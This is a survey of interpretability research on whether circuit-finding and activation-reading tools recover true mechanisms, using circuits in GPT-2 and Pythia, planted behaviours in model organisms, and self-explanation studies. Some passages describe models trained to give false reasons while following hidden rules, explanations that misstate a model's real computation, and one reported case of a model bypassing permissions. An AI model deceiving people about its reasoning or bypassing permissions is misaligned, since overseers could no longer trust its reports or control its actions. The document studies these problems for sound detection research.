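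These totals exaggerate the disagreement. The team didn't require every part of a circuit to be necessary, so one circuit can be another with unnecessary neurons added. Some of the algorithms are also nearly the same. In the network with the 24 interpretations, only four of 56 candidate formulas for XOR passed the intervention test. Two of those four use the same neurons and differ only in whether a high output means "true" or "false".

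### Low-overlap circuits in GPT-2 small

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for different circuits that do the same task. Chen and colleagues did this for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. They trained a mask to find one circuit, then trained another with a penalty for reusing the first one's edges. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each always scored the right name higher when the team set all edges outside it to zero. They shared 96 edges, an intersection over union of 4.1%. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

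After 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. With just those 11 edges, the model chose the right name more than 90% of the time, and with just three of them, it did so 86.7% of the time. The three edges form a path from the input through the first MLP layer and head 7 of layer 10 to the output.

This head is one of the negative name movers, which lower the right answer's logit in the full model. The small circuit may succeed because it cuts off the signals that control the head's attention. If the head then attends to all words about equally, it will suppress the repeated name more than the name that appears once. That would give the right answer, but the head would be working differently than it does in the full model. Chen and colleagues counted right answers rather than agreement with the model, so their test couldn't detect this difference.

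A stricter search criterion reduced the variety of circuits. With another mask-learning method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when the search optimized for the right answer, but by 34% when circuits had to match all of the full model's output probabilities. Some of the alternative circuits therefore appear only because the search criterion is too loose.

The evidence against a common core is also mixed. No single edge is indispensable, but the circuits aren't completely unrelated. When the team removed the three edges from the circuits it had already found, their average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When it searched for new circuits without those edges, it found none for the whole task that was more than 80% accurate. It found good circuits without them only after separating the sentences by the order of the names. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model hardly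 changed its accuracy, but removing any two cut it to about 31%.

### One model, 15,840 combinations of settings

Chen and colleagues deliberately looked for different circuits, while Mahale asked how much circuits would differ if analysts made different reasonable choices. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. Such documents would be of little use if two competent analysts with the same tool reached conflicting conclusions.

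Mahale also used the indirect object task in GPT-2 small and varied seven choices: the search objective, the kind of ablation, how the prompts were corrupted, the performance measure, the threshold for circuit size, the prompt wording and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Runs with one of the search objectives always crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold and 8,279 did not.

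A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where the model does the task (early, middle or late layers) and how many components are involved (sparse, moderate or distributed). The most common statement, at 41.1%, was that the behaviour is distributed over early layers. The next, at 28.5%, was that it depends on a few components in late layers. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. Standardising the performance measure lowered this figure more than standardising any other single choice, but only to 59.4%.

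The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges, but this low figure partly reflects differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from ten edges to 10,000, and a ten-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one has an overlap of 0.1%. Based on the sizes Mahale reports, about 47% of the pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4% even if the smaller circuit had been entirely inside the larger.

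Size also affected the statements. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still differed on which layers mattered, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes. The search methods therefore found something real about the model, but not enough for analysts to agree reliably on even a rough location.

The 27.1% figure is the best estimate of disagreement about location, but it includes many circuits that barely work. About a third of the circuits had only ten edges, and these were right about 51% of the time, no better than guessing between two names. A careful analyst would probably reject such a circuit before reporting its location.

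### Do different circuits do the same thing?

Analysts could disagree about which edges belong in a circuit and still have found the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task. After a sequence such as "A B C D" and some unrelated words, the model sees "A B C" again and has to predict "D". The team divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data, and added a mixed condition. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

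The circuits differed a lot, even when the words came from the same band. In the largest model, two circuits had an average intersection over union of 0.385 if they came from the same band and 0.366 if they came from different bands. The team then tested whether the edges found for only one band did anything special for that band. They added those edges to the core that all five conditions shared and measured

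transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

If edges found only for rare words raise accuracy by 50 percentage points on rare words and by 47 points on other words, the efficiency is 47/50 = 94%. The actual averages ranged from 81% to 97%, so these edges helped almost equally with every kind of word. In all but the smallest model, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve almost all of the circuits' accuracy.

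To check that the test could detect different mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from a memorised table when given another. Separate ablations confirmed that these two rules depended on different components. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other (efficiency was −6%), so the high values on the copying task weren't inevitable.

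The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found for the two rarer bands of words were right 92.1% of the time on the two more frequent bands, but circuits found for frequent words were right only 71.7% of the time on rare words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. When they repeated the experiment on subject-verb agreement, the gap was mostly in the opposite direction.

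### How far the two studies conflict

Mahale calls this study the strongest objection to the design of the settings experiment. If all the circuits were interchangeable, the conflicting statements would describe one mechanism in different ways. To rule this out, Mahale checked which examples each circuit got right, and found that the circuits made different mistakes. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of examples, almost exactly the agreement expected by chance given their accuracies (Cohen's kappa was 0.015).

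The designs differ in several ways that matter here:

| | Mahale | Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 small | Five Pythia models |
| Task | Indirect object | Copying a sequence, with a smaller test on verb agreement |
| What varied | The analyst's settings | How common the words were |
| Accuracy of the circuits | About 51% to 95%, depending on size | At least 80% of the full model's, except in the smallest model |
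| Test of sameness | Being right on the same examples | Being about as accurate on other inputs |

The last row explains much of the apparent conflict. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, which is much higher than 60% but close to what chance would produce. These circuits were right about 88% to 96% of the time, and two unrelated circuits with those accuracies would agree on roughly 79% to 92% of examples. The Pythia circuits' kappa must therefore be low too, and many of the circuits that Makou and colleagues call interchangeable would also fail by Mahale's standard.

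Both studies could therefore be right about their own circuits. Makou and colleagues kept the settings fixed and compared circuits that worked, so their results don't show how much the analyst's choices matter. Mahale included circuits that hardly worked, and different mistakes by poor circuits don't show that the model has several mechanisms. Running the transfer tests on only the accurate circuits from Mahale's grid would be a more direct comparison.

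The title *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also goes further than equal accuracy can support, since the Clock and Pizza networks both add correctly but use different algorithms. The common core is better evidence for one mechanism. Makou and colleagues say they haven't settled whether the models contain several independent pathways or ACDC just picks different edges around a single pathway.

### When overlap depends on the counting rule

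Researchers can also create agreement between circuits by accident. Sheng and Fu compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads of an ordinary model and a sparse model. On proofs that both models solved, the average overlap was 0.666 with ties broken in a fixed order, but only 0.028 with ties broken at random. If the same 100 heads tie in both models, a fixed order selects the same ten from each.

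They also compared groups of connections instead of heads. The overlap was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for groups sampled at random according to their scores. Extracting a circuit twice from the same sparse model gave a much higher overlap, 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77. An overlap score therefore means little unless it is compared with the overlap expected by chance for the same kind of object.

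High overlap between two circuits, even when it isn't due to chance, doesn't prove that they do the same thing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks, each made up of the top-ranked tenth of components. With one search method, the circuits for any two tasks in the Gemma 2 models had an overlap of at least 0.62, and those for Boolean logic and the indirect object task were identical. The difference in how the models perform these tasks must lie inside the components or in the connections between them, which a list of components doesn't record.

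### How many neurons are necessary?

Researchers often present a small group of neurons as the cause of an answer, which raises similar questions. The interpretability company Goodfire reported that a Qwen model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba" after the company removed 18 neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested smaller groups in three smaller models. A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

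One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Across about ten such questions per model, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer (here, "Simba") in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

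The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

Simple addition can explain much of this. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 1. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons are enough to overturn it, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the lead is 7.5, eight neurons are needed, and any two sets of eight must share at least four. Yavuz found this pattern, with separate subsets in 13 of the 15 cases where the lead was below 4 but in only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, but the neurons' effects were roughly additive.

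If the neurons all contribute to one total, the subsets are parts of the same mechanism, each large enough to change the answer. An answer key would be wrong if it listed only one of these subsets or treated them as separate mechanisms.

The groups of neurons worked almost equally well on other wordings of the same question. Across all subsets, the effects on the original and new wordings had a correlation of about 0.97 or 0.98. On different questions, the same neurons typically reduced the lead by only 9% to 18%, compared with more than 150% on their own question. This suggests they were fairly specific, but activations from an unrelated question also did a lot of damage, so part of the effect was general disruption.

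In a separate experiment on capital cities, a group of 12 neurons passed most of these checks even though it wasn't specific to individual questions. Setting the neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also held on new questions. But replacing their activations with those from other capital-city questions changed almost nothing, because the neurons output nearly the same values every time. A comparison with random neurons wouldn't have revealed this.

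### Grading without a single answer

One remedy is to compare what circuits do instead of which edges they contain. A method would then not be penalised for choosing an equivalent edge, and transfer tests can reveal different mechanisms, as the two-rule experiment showed. The comparison has to use only the edges that the method selected, because including others could make an incomplete circuit look faithful. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each selected component, the accuracy of the shared core rose by 22 to 85 percentage points.

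But researchers use known circuits to check whether a method has found the mechanism as well as the behaviour, and a purely functional comparison checks only the behaviour. The comparison should therefore include more than average accuracy, such as whether two circuits make the same mistakes as the full model and respond in the same way when researchers alter an intermediate step.

Another option is to accept a set of correct answers and score each circuit against the closest one. If either of two heads can carry a name to the end of a sentence, a circuit with either head could count as correct. This would work for the networks that Méloux and colleagues studied, because they could list the alternatives, but in GPT-2 small, researchers can only sample possible circuits.

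Makou and colleagues recommend running a search at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This removes edges found by chance, but it can also remove real alternatives, because if three runs find three separate routes, no edge appears in most of them. Accepting several circuits as correct also requires a test for which ones qualify, and accuracy alone is too lenient. It could admit the three-edge circuit that Chen and colleagues found, which may not work as the full model does. Méloux and colleagues considered always choosing the smallest circuit, but they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation.

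Researchers can also report their settings and how much the result depends on them. Sheng and Fu ask for the extraction rule, the threshold, the treatment of ties and a random baseline, among other things. Mahale proposes a stricter procedure in which researchers list and run every defensible combination of settings, then accept a statement only if a large enough share of the combinations supports it. In the GPT-2 experiment, the most common statement had 41.1% support, far below the most lenient requirement of 80%.

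This procedure would expose fragile results without requiring a regulator to know which settings are right. But the share depends on which combinations count as defensible, and adding settings that produce poor circuits can lower it. Even when all the methods agree, they could be making the same mistake. Settings are worth reporting in every study, but reporting them can't supply a correct answer on its own.

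Some conclusions hold even if other circuits would preserve the model's behaviour equally well. In one of their sparse models, Sheng and Fu removed the components that appeared in the circuits for combined proofs but not in those for simpler proofs. Accuracy on combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simpler ones stayed above 99%. This shows that the removed components matter more for combined proofs than for simpler ones.

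### Does building in the circuit solve the problem?

Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for an ordinary language model, which is one reason to use networks with built-in circuits. In a network compiled by Tracr, the mechanism's location is fairly clear because nearly all the other weights are zero. Strict interchange intervention training gives a weaker guarantee for trained networks by penalising any effect from swapping components outside the intended circuit. A method that reports a separate route through components outside that circuit is therefore probably wrong.

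The meaning of each component is less certain. The training rewards a network for passing interchange interventions based on one program, but Méloux and colleagues found networks that passed such tests perfectly for more than one algorithm. A perfect score shows that the intended program is a valid description under those tests, but another program that divides the computation differently may also be valid. Their networks were trained in the ordinary way, so we can't tell from their counts how many alternatives would remain after strict training.

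The boundary of the circuit is also partly a choice, because it depends on the ablation method. A component with a constant output can belong to the circuit when ablation sets that output to zero, but not when ablation swaps in the component's output from another input, since the swap changes nothing. Some edges between the intended components may also do nothing. Benchmarks could state which ablation defines the circuit, list any known equivalent circuits and leave doubtful edges unscored. A built-in circuit would then be good evidence about which components carry out a computation, but less complete evidence about every edge or the right description in words.

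## What can serve as the reference in large language models?

In 2025, Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. According to the trace, one path estimates that the answer is about 92, while a parallel path uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit must be 5. Together they give 95. But when researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

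The model's explanation is probably unfaithful, but the trace of its computation is also an inference. To produce the trace, Anthropic's researchers trained a more readable substitute for the model's MLP layers and followed the connections between the substitute's features, and they describe the resulting diagrams as partial accounts. The trace is much better evidence than the model's own explanation, but it isn't a known circuit.

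No large language model has a fully known circuit, because researchers have built known circuits only into small networks. For larger models, they can instead train in a particular behaviour and check whether an investigator finds it, or change the model's input or activations and check whether an explanation predicts the result.

### Planting a behaviour

A planted behaviour is one that researchers train into a model so that they know what an investigator should find. They call the resulting model a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in laboratories. Usually they train a finished model further, either on conversations that show the behaviour or on documents that imply it, such as news articles that treat a false fact as common knowledge.

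Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether the training method affects how easy the behaviour is to find. They planted three harmless behaviours in models with about a billion parameters:

- believing eight false facts about baking, for example that cakes need an oven at 450°F
- favouring Italian dishes when the subject is food
- mentioning submarines when the subject is military

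They used seven training methods. Three used conversations, documents, or pairs of responses in which the preferred response shows the behaviour. Three more added an equal amount of unrelated text to the same kinds of data. The last repeated one stage of the model's original training with less than 2.5% of the data altered or added, to imitate how a behaviour might arise by accident. With two base models and some repeated runs, this produced 61 models.

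A behaviour that appears more often may be easier to find, so the team adjusted the training until models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. On 435 relevant prompts, nearly all the models showed the behaviour at a rate within six percentage points of the rate for the model from the repeated training stage. On unrelated prompts, the models in the main results showed the behaviour at most 1% of the time.

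One of the tools they tested was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They scored it as follows:

1. Run the altered model and the original on texts unrelated to the behaviour, and subtract the original's activations from the altered model's.
2. Ask the activation oracle to describe the differences in words.
3. Show these descriptions to a language model that doesn't know the planted behaviour, and ask it what the training changed.
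4. Ask another language model, which does know the behaviour, whether the answer is right.

The score is the share of answers judged correct, averaged over two judging prompts, a lenient one that accepts answers with the right topic and a stricter one. Scores varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of methods differed between behaviours. The models from the repeated training stage were usually among the hardest to interpret.

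Results from the logit lens show how large the differences can be. The team applied it to the activation differences and added up the probabilities of the words that a judge considered relevant to the behaviour. These are the results for five submarine models, all based on OLMo 2:

| Training method | Relevant responses that mention submarines | Probability on relevant words |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated stage of original training | 80.5% | 0.03 |
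| Response pairs with unrelated text | 77.5% | 0.10 |
| Response pairs only | 74.9% | 0.21 |
| Conversations with unrelated text | 76.6% | 0.16 |
| Conversations only | 75.2% | 0.69 |

The models mention submarines about equally often, but the logit lens gives relevant words 20 times as much probability in the last model as in the first. Someone who tried it on only one model could have concluded that it works very well or hardly at all, depending on the model.

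Earlier researchers found that adding unrelated text to the training data makes a planted behaviour harder to detect. That happened here with the logit lens, but not reliably with the activation oracle. In eight comparisons, the added text clearly lowered the oracle's score twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times.

Behaviours were harder to find when a model had learned them from another altered model. The team trained fresh models on transcripts from the altered ones until they showed the behaviours about as often. The activation oracle averaged 16.3% on these models, compared with 41.1% on the directly trained ones. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training texts were unnatural in style and left traces in the activations, whereas the fresh models learned from more ordinary responses. The differences between methods probably aren't due to chance, because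 training on the same data in a different order hardly changed the scores. However, the team tested this only with the baking facts, which were hard to find anyway.

Even a realistic planted behaviour is a limited reference. Researchers know what the model does but not which components do it, so an investigator who answers "submarines" can get full marks without explaining any of the computation. The training may also have changed the model in ways nobody intended, and an investigator who correctly reports one of those changes gets no credit.

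### True, false and missing reasons

An investigator may not need to look inside a model that gives its reasons truthfully. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues therefore planted decision rules in models and also controlled the reasons the models gave. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma 2 model to answer yes-or-no questions based on ten facts, only one to four of which mattered. In one example, the model answers "yes" to a question about a policy violation because oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70.

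A third of the models learned to give the true rule as their reason, and a third learned no reasons. The rest learned to cite a false rule about entirely different facts, such as whether the user is authorised, while still answering according to the true rule.

To test a tool, the team gave GPT-5.1 ten of a model's answers and the tool's output for the same ten questions. GPT-5.1 wrote the rule it inferred, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 other questions. The table shows the percentage of predictions that matched the model's answers. Guessing would score about 50%.

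| Information in addition to the ten answers | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The models' own reasons were the most useful information when true and the least useful when false. Gradients and relevance patching, a related method that traces a decision back to parts of the input, helped in all three conditions. Circuit tracing, the kind of method Anthropic used on Claude, did not reliably help.

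Relevance patching, the best tool, scored only slightly higher than a program that had no access to the model's activations or reasons. Zhong and colleagues wrote the program to search for decision trees consistent with the ten answers, and it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. The program did have the advantage that its search was limited to decision trees, which were the correct kind of rule.

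Relevance patching did much better at identifying which facts mattered. In the models without reasons, its F1 score for naming the right facts was 78.4%, compared with 61.6% for the ten answers alone. For questions about buying a car, whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in the importance scores behind relevance patching's results. With the logit lens, it accounted for only 2%, while 47% depended on which fact it was, so the scores mostly reflected what the question was about rather than what determined the answer.

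Zhong and colleagues regard their models as an easy case, since each rule depends on a few clearly labelled facts. A tool that fails on them is unlikely to do well on harder problems. Success would be weaker evidence of how a tool performs elsewhere, partly because these models learned their false reasons from a fixed pattern, whereas false reasons that arise in ordinary training may be only partly wrong, or wrong only on some questions.

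### Damage caused by the training

Planting a behaviour can also damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose comparing each altered model with the original on three criteria:

- **The behaviour is present.** It should appear when its trigger is in the prompt and disappear when the trigger is removed.
- **The model keeps its abilities.** Wang and colleagues measure its general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and its conversation with MT-Bench, in which a language model rates its replies.
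- **Its outputs are natural.** A judge shouldn't be able to tell its written reasoning from the original's. The difference between the two models' activations on unrelated text also shouldn't give the behaviour away.

Wang and colleagues applied these checks to 80 of the Pando models that had learned no reasons. The models scored 85.7% for conversation and 46.7% for natural reasoning, where 100% means as good as the original. Some had learned to answer "yes" or "no" so strongly that they produced nothing when asked for an explanation. Wang and colleagues then used pairs of preferred and rejected responses to plant the same rules in new models, which regained much of the lost performance.

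The damage seems to have affected at least one tool's results. The logit lens became better at recovering the rule, especially in the models whose knowledge and conversation had improved most. In 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens also found more in those closer to the original, and its score correlated with general knowledge (0.76) and conversation (0.61). The Pando result is stronger evidence because it compares models with the same rule, whereas the 19 models differ in both behaviour and training method.

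Researchers had mainly worried that planted behaviours were too easy to find. These results suggest that careless training can also make them too hard to find, at least with the logit lens. Wang and colleagues recommend training on response pairs and then averaging the new weights with the old:

final weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

A value of q near 1 keeps the behaviour strong, and a lower value brings the model closer to the original. The team used this approach to plant biases in medical reasoning, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. They compared each case with a version that didn't mention the patient's sex, to check that this detail triggered the bias.

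The criteria treat the original model as the standard for what is natural. This makes sense for general abilities, but a bias learned in ordinary training might also leave obvious traces in a model's activations. If so, a planted bias without such traces could be less realistic than one with them.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Researchers can measure how a model responds to changes in its input without planting anything. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests whether explanations help a reader predict how 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, answer slightly changed questions. Other language models serve as the readers, so the team could collect far more predictions than in studies with human readers.

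The questions came from real datasets about matters such as medical diagnoses and employees leaving their jobs. For each question, the team found another record that differed in at most two features. Five language models predicted the answer for the second record, once with the explanation of the first answer and once without it. The measure is

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

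The gain is the share of errors that explanations remove. If they raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20 = 25%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were more capable.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, and explained that when the numbers are equal it follows the principle of not taking active measures. When the team swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

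An explanation that leads to correct predictions can still misdescribe the computation. Anyone who believed Claude's explanation that it carries the one would correctly predict its answers to other sums. They could also predict those answers without the explanation, so it would not measurably improve their predictions. To tell whether Claude carries the one or uses parallel paths, researchers have to change something inside the model.

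### Training models to predict interventions

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the results of such changes to train models. In one task, the researchers replaced some of the activations for "Paris is the capital of" with those for "Rome is the capital of". The model being trained, called the explainer, had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. In another task, a multiple-choice question came with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer had to predict the answer without the hint. The researchers had already run each experiment, so they could check the predictions.

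The target was Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba. The table shows how often each explainer's whole prediction was right:

| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made a large difference, and Qwen was better than Llama at predicting Qwen's results. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations, meaning they can use information about themselves that another model can't.

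Simpler explanations could account for at least part of Qwen's advantage. In the activation task, the explainer received the replacement activations as part of its input, and Qwen may be better at reading activations from its own network. A third task supports this. Two models closely related to Llama 3.1 8B described its features about as well as it did, while a much larger Llama model did no better. In the hint task, Qwen could have answered the question again while ignoring the hint, without using any information about how the hint had affected it.

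The quality of the reference also varied between tasks. The team directly measured the effects of replacing activations and removing hints, but for the feature descriptions it used labels written by an automated method as the reference. When the team tested how well descriptions predicted the features' activity, the trained model's descriptions scored slightly higher than the labels it had learned from (45.1 compared with 43.3), so the labels were useful for training but imperfect as a reference.

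### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

In hint experiments, researchers already know the likely cause because they added the hint themselves. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) wanted to test explanations of behaviour whose cause nobody knew in advance. They built CHIVE, a system in which AI agents look for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and investigate it by editing the prompts.

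For example, Gemma 3 was explaining a program with a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after an agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b". The original names apparently caused the mistake.

Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effect of each edit as the reference. CHIVE's agents also write an explanation of each behaviour, but these aren't used because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. A claim that an edit changes the behaviour counts as true if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it moved by no more than 15. Effects between the two limits are left out. Renaming the inputs reduced the rate of the mistake about randomNum from 87% to 3%,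 so the claim that this edit changes the behaviour counts as true.

The team then tested whether tools that read activations help to predict these results. Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some versions it could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. None of the tools improved on reading the conversation alone. This held for two target models, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Another AI model tried overnight to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

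The tools sometimes helped. For randomNum, the natural-language autoencoder output that the model was "likely generating a random integer between min and max", a useful clue that the names had misled the model. In other cases, the tools missed the cause or pointed to the wrong one. Their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Only 0.6% of the natural-language autoencoder's true claims explicitly described one as causing the other.

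These tools had previously helped investigators find planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as a concept that isn't in the prompt, such as submarines in a conversation about something else. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually already in the prompt, and the difficulty is working out which part mattered. A tool could therefore do well with planted behaviours by detecting out-of-place concepts, without being able to identify causes.

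In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues discuss what this means for Anthropic, which uses similar tools in its published safety reports. One report concluded that a model had viewed its bypassing of permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them if it had viewed this as illegitimate, which is a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such claims as suggestive evidence unless an experiment has tested them. They add that most of the behaviours CHIVE found were simple, and that the tools may work better on more sophisticated ones.

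The tools could only read activations, because a tool that could change the prompt or activations would come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. CHIVE therefore doesn't test activation patching or other methods that intervene. It also needs a clean edit for each suspected cause, and there may be none when researchers want to know, for example, whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

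### Do models know their own causes?

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on CHIVE's results, and the models became much better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour. They also improved on hint experiments, although the training data contained none. Training them to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

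The team found no sign of privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other, and neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did. Li and colleagues had compared Qwen with the base version of the same Llama model and found a clear advantage for Qwen. The tasks may explain the difference. A model can fairly easily answer again without a hint, but it can't so easily work out how often 30 responses to an edited prompt would contain a particular mistake. The advantage for self-explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* is also weaker evidence of privileged access than it seems, since the other models had no training data about the model they were explaining.

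A correct prediction also doesn't show that a model's explanation was based on the real cause of its answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with an added sentence that attributed a wrong answer to an expert. In three models, the added sentence made that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more common. At most 1.8% of explanations credited the expert in three of the four models tested, and 6.4% did in the other. The expert's opinion might still have influenced the explanations without appearing in them.

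Eftekharizadeh looked for a pattern of activations that identified which answer the expert had endorsed, then altered it while the model was explaining itself. In one model, this had a large effect on the probabilities for the next word. Eftekharizadeh also found a pattern in the same way after shuffling the labels, so that it carried no information about the expert's answer. Altering this pattern produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so most of the effect came from disturbing the model rather than from changing what it represented about the expert.

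A fourth model passed one of these tests, but the real and shuffled patterns changed its activations by different amounts, which could explain the result. Eftekharizadeh doesn't conclude that the explanations are independent of the expert, because the information could reach them by a route that the experiments didn't test.
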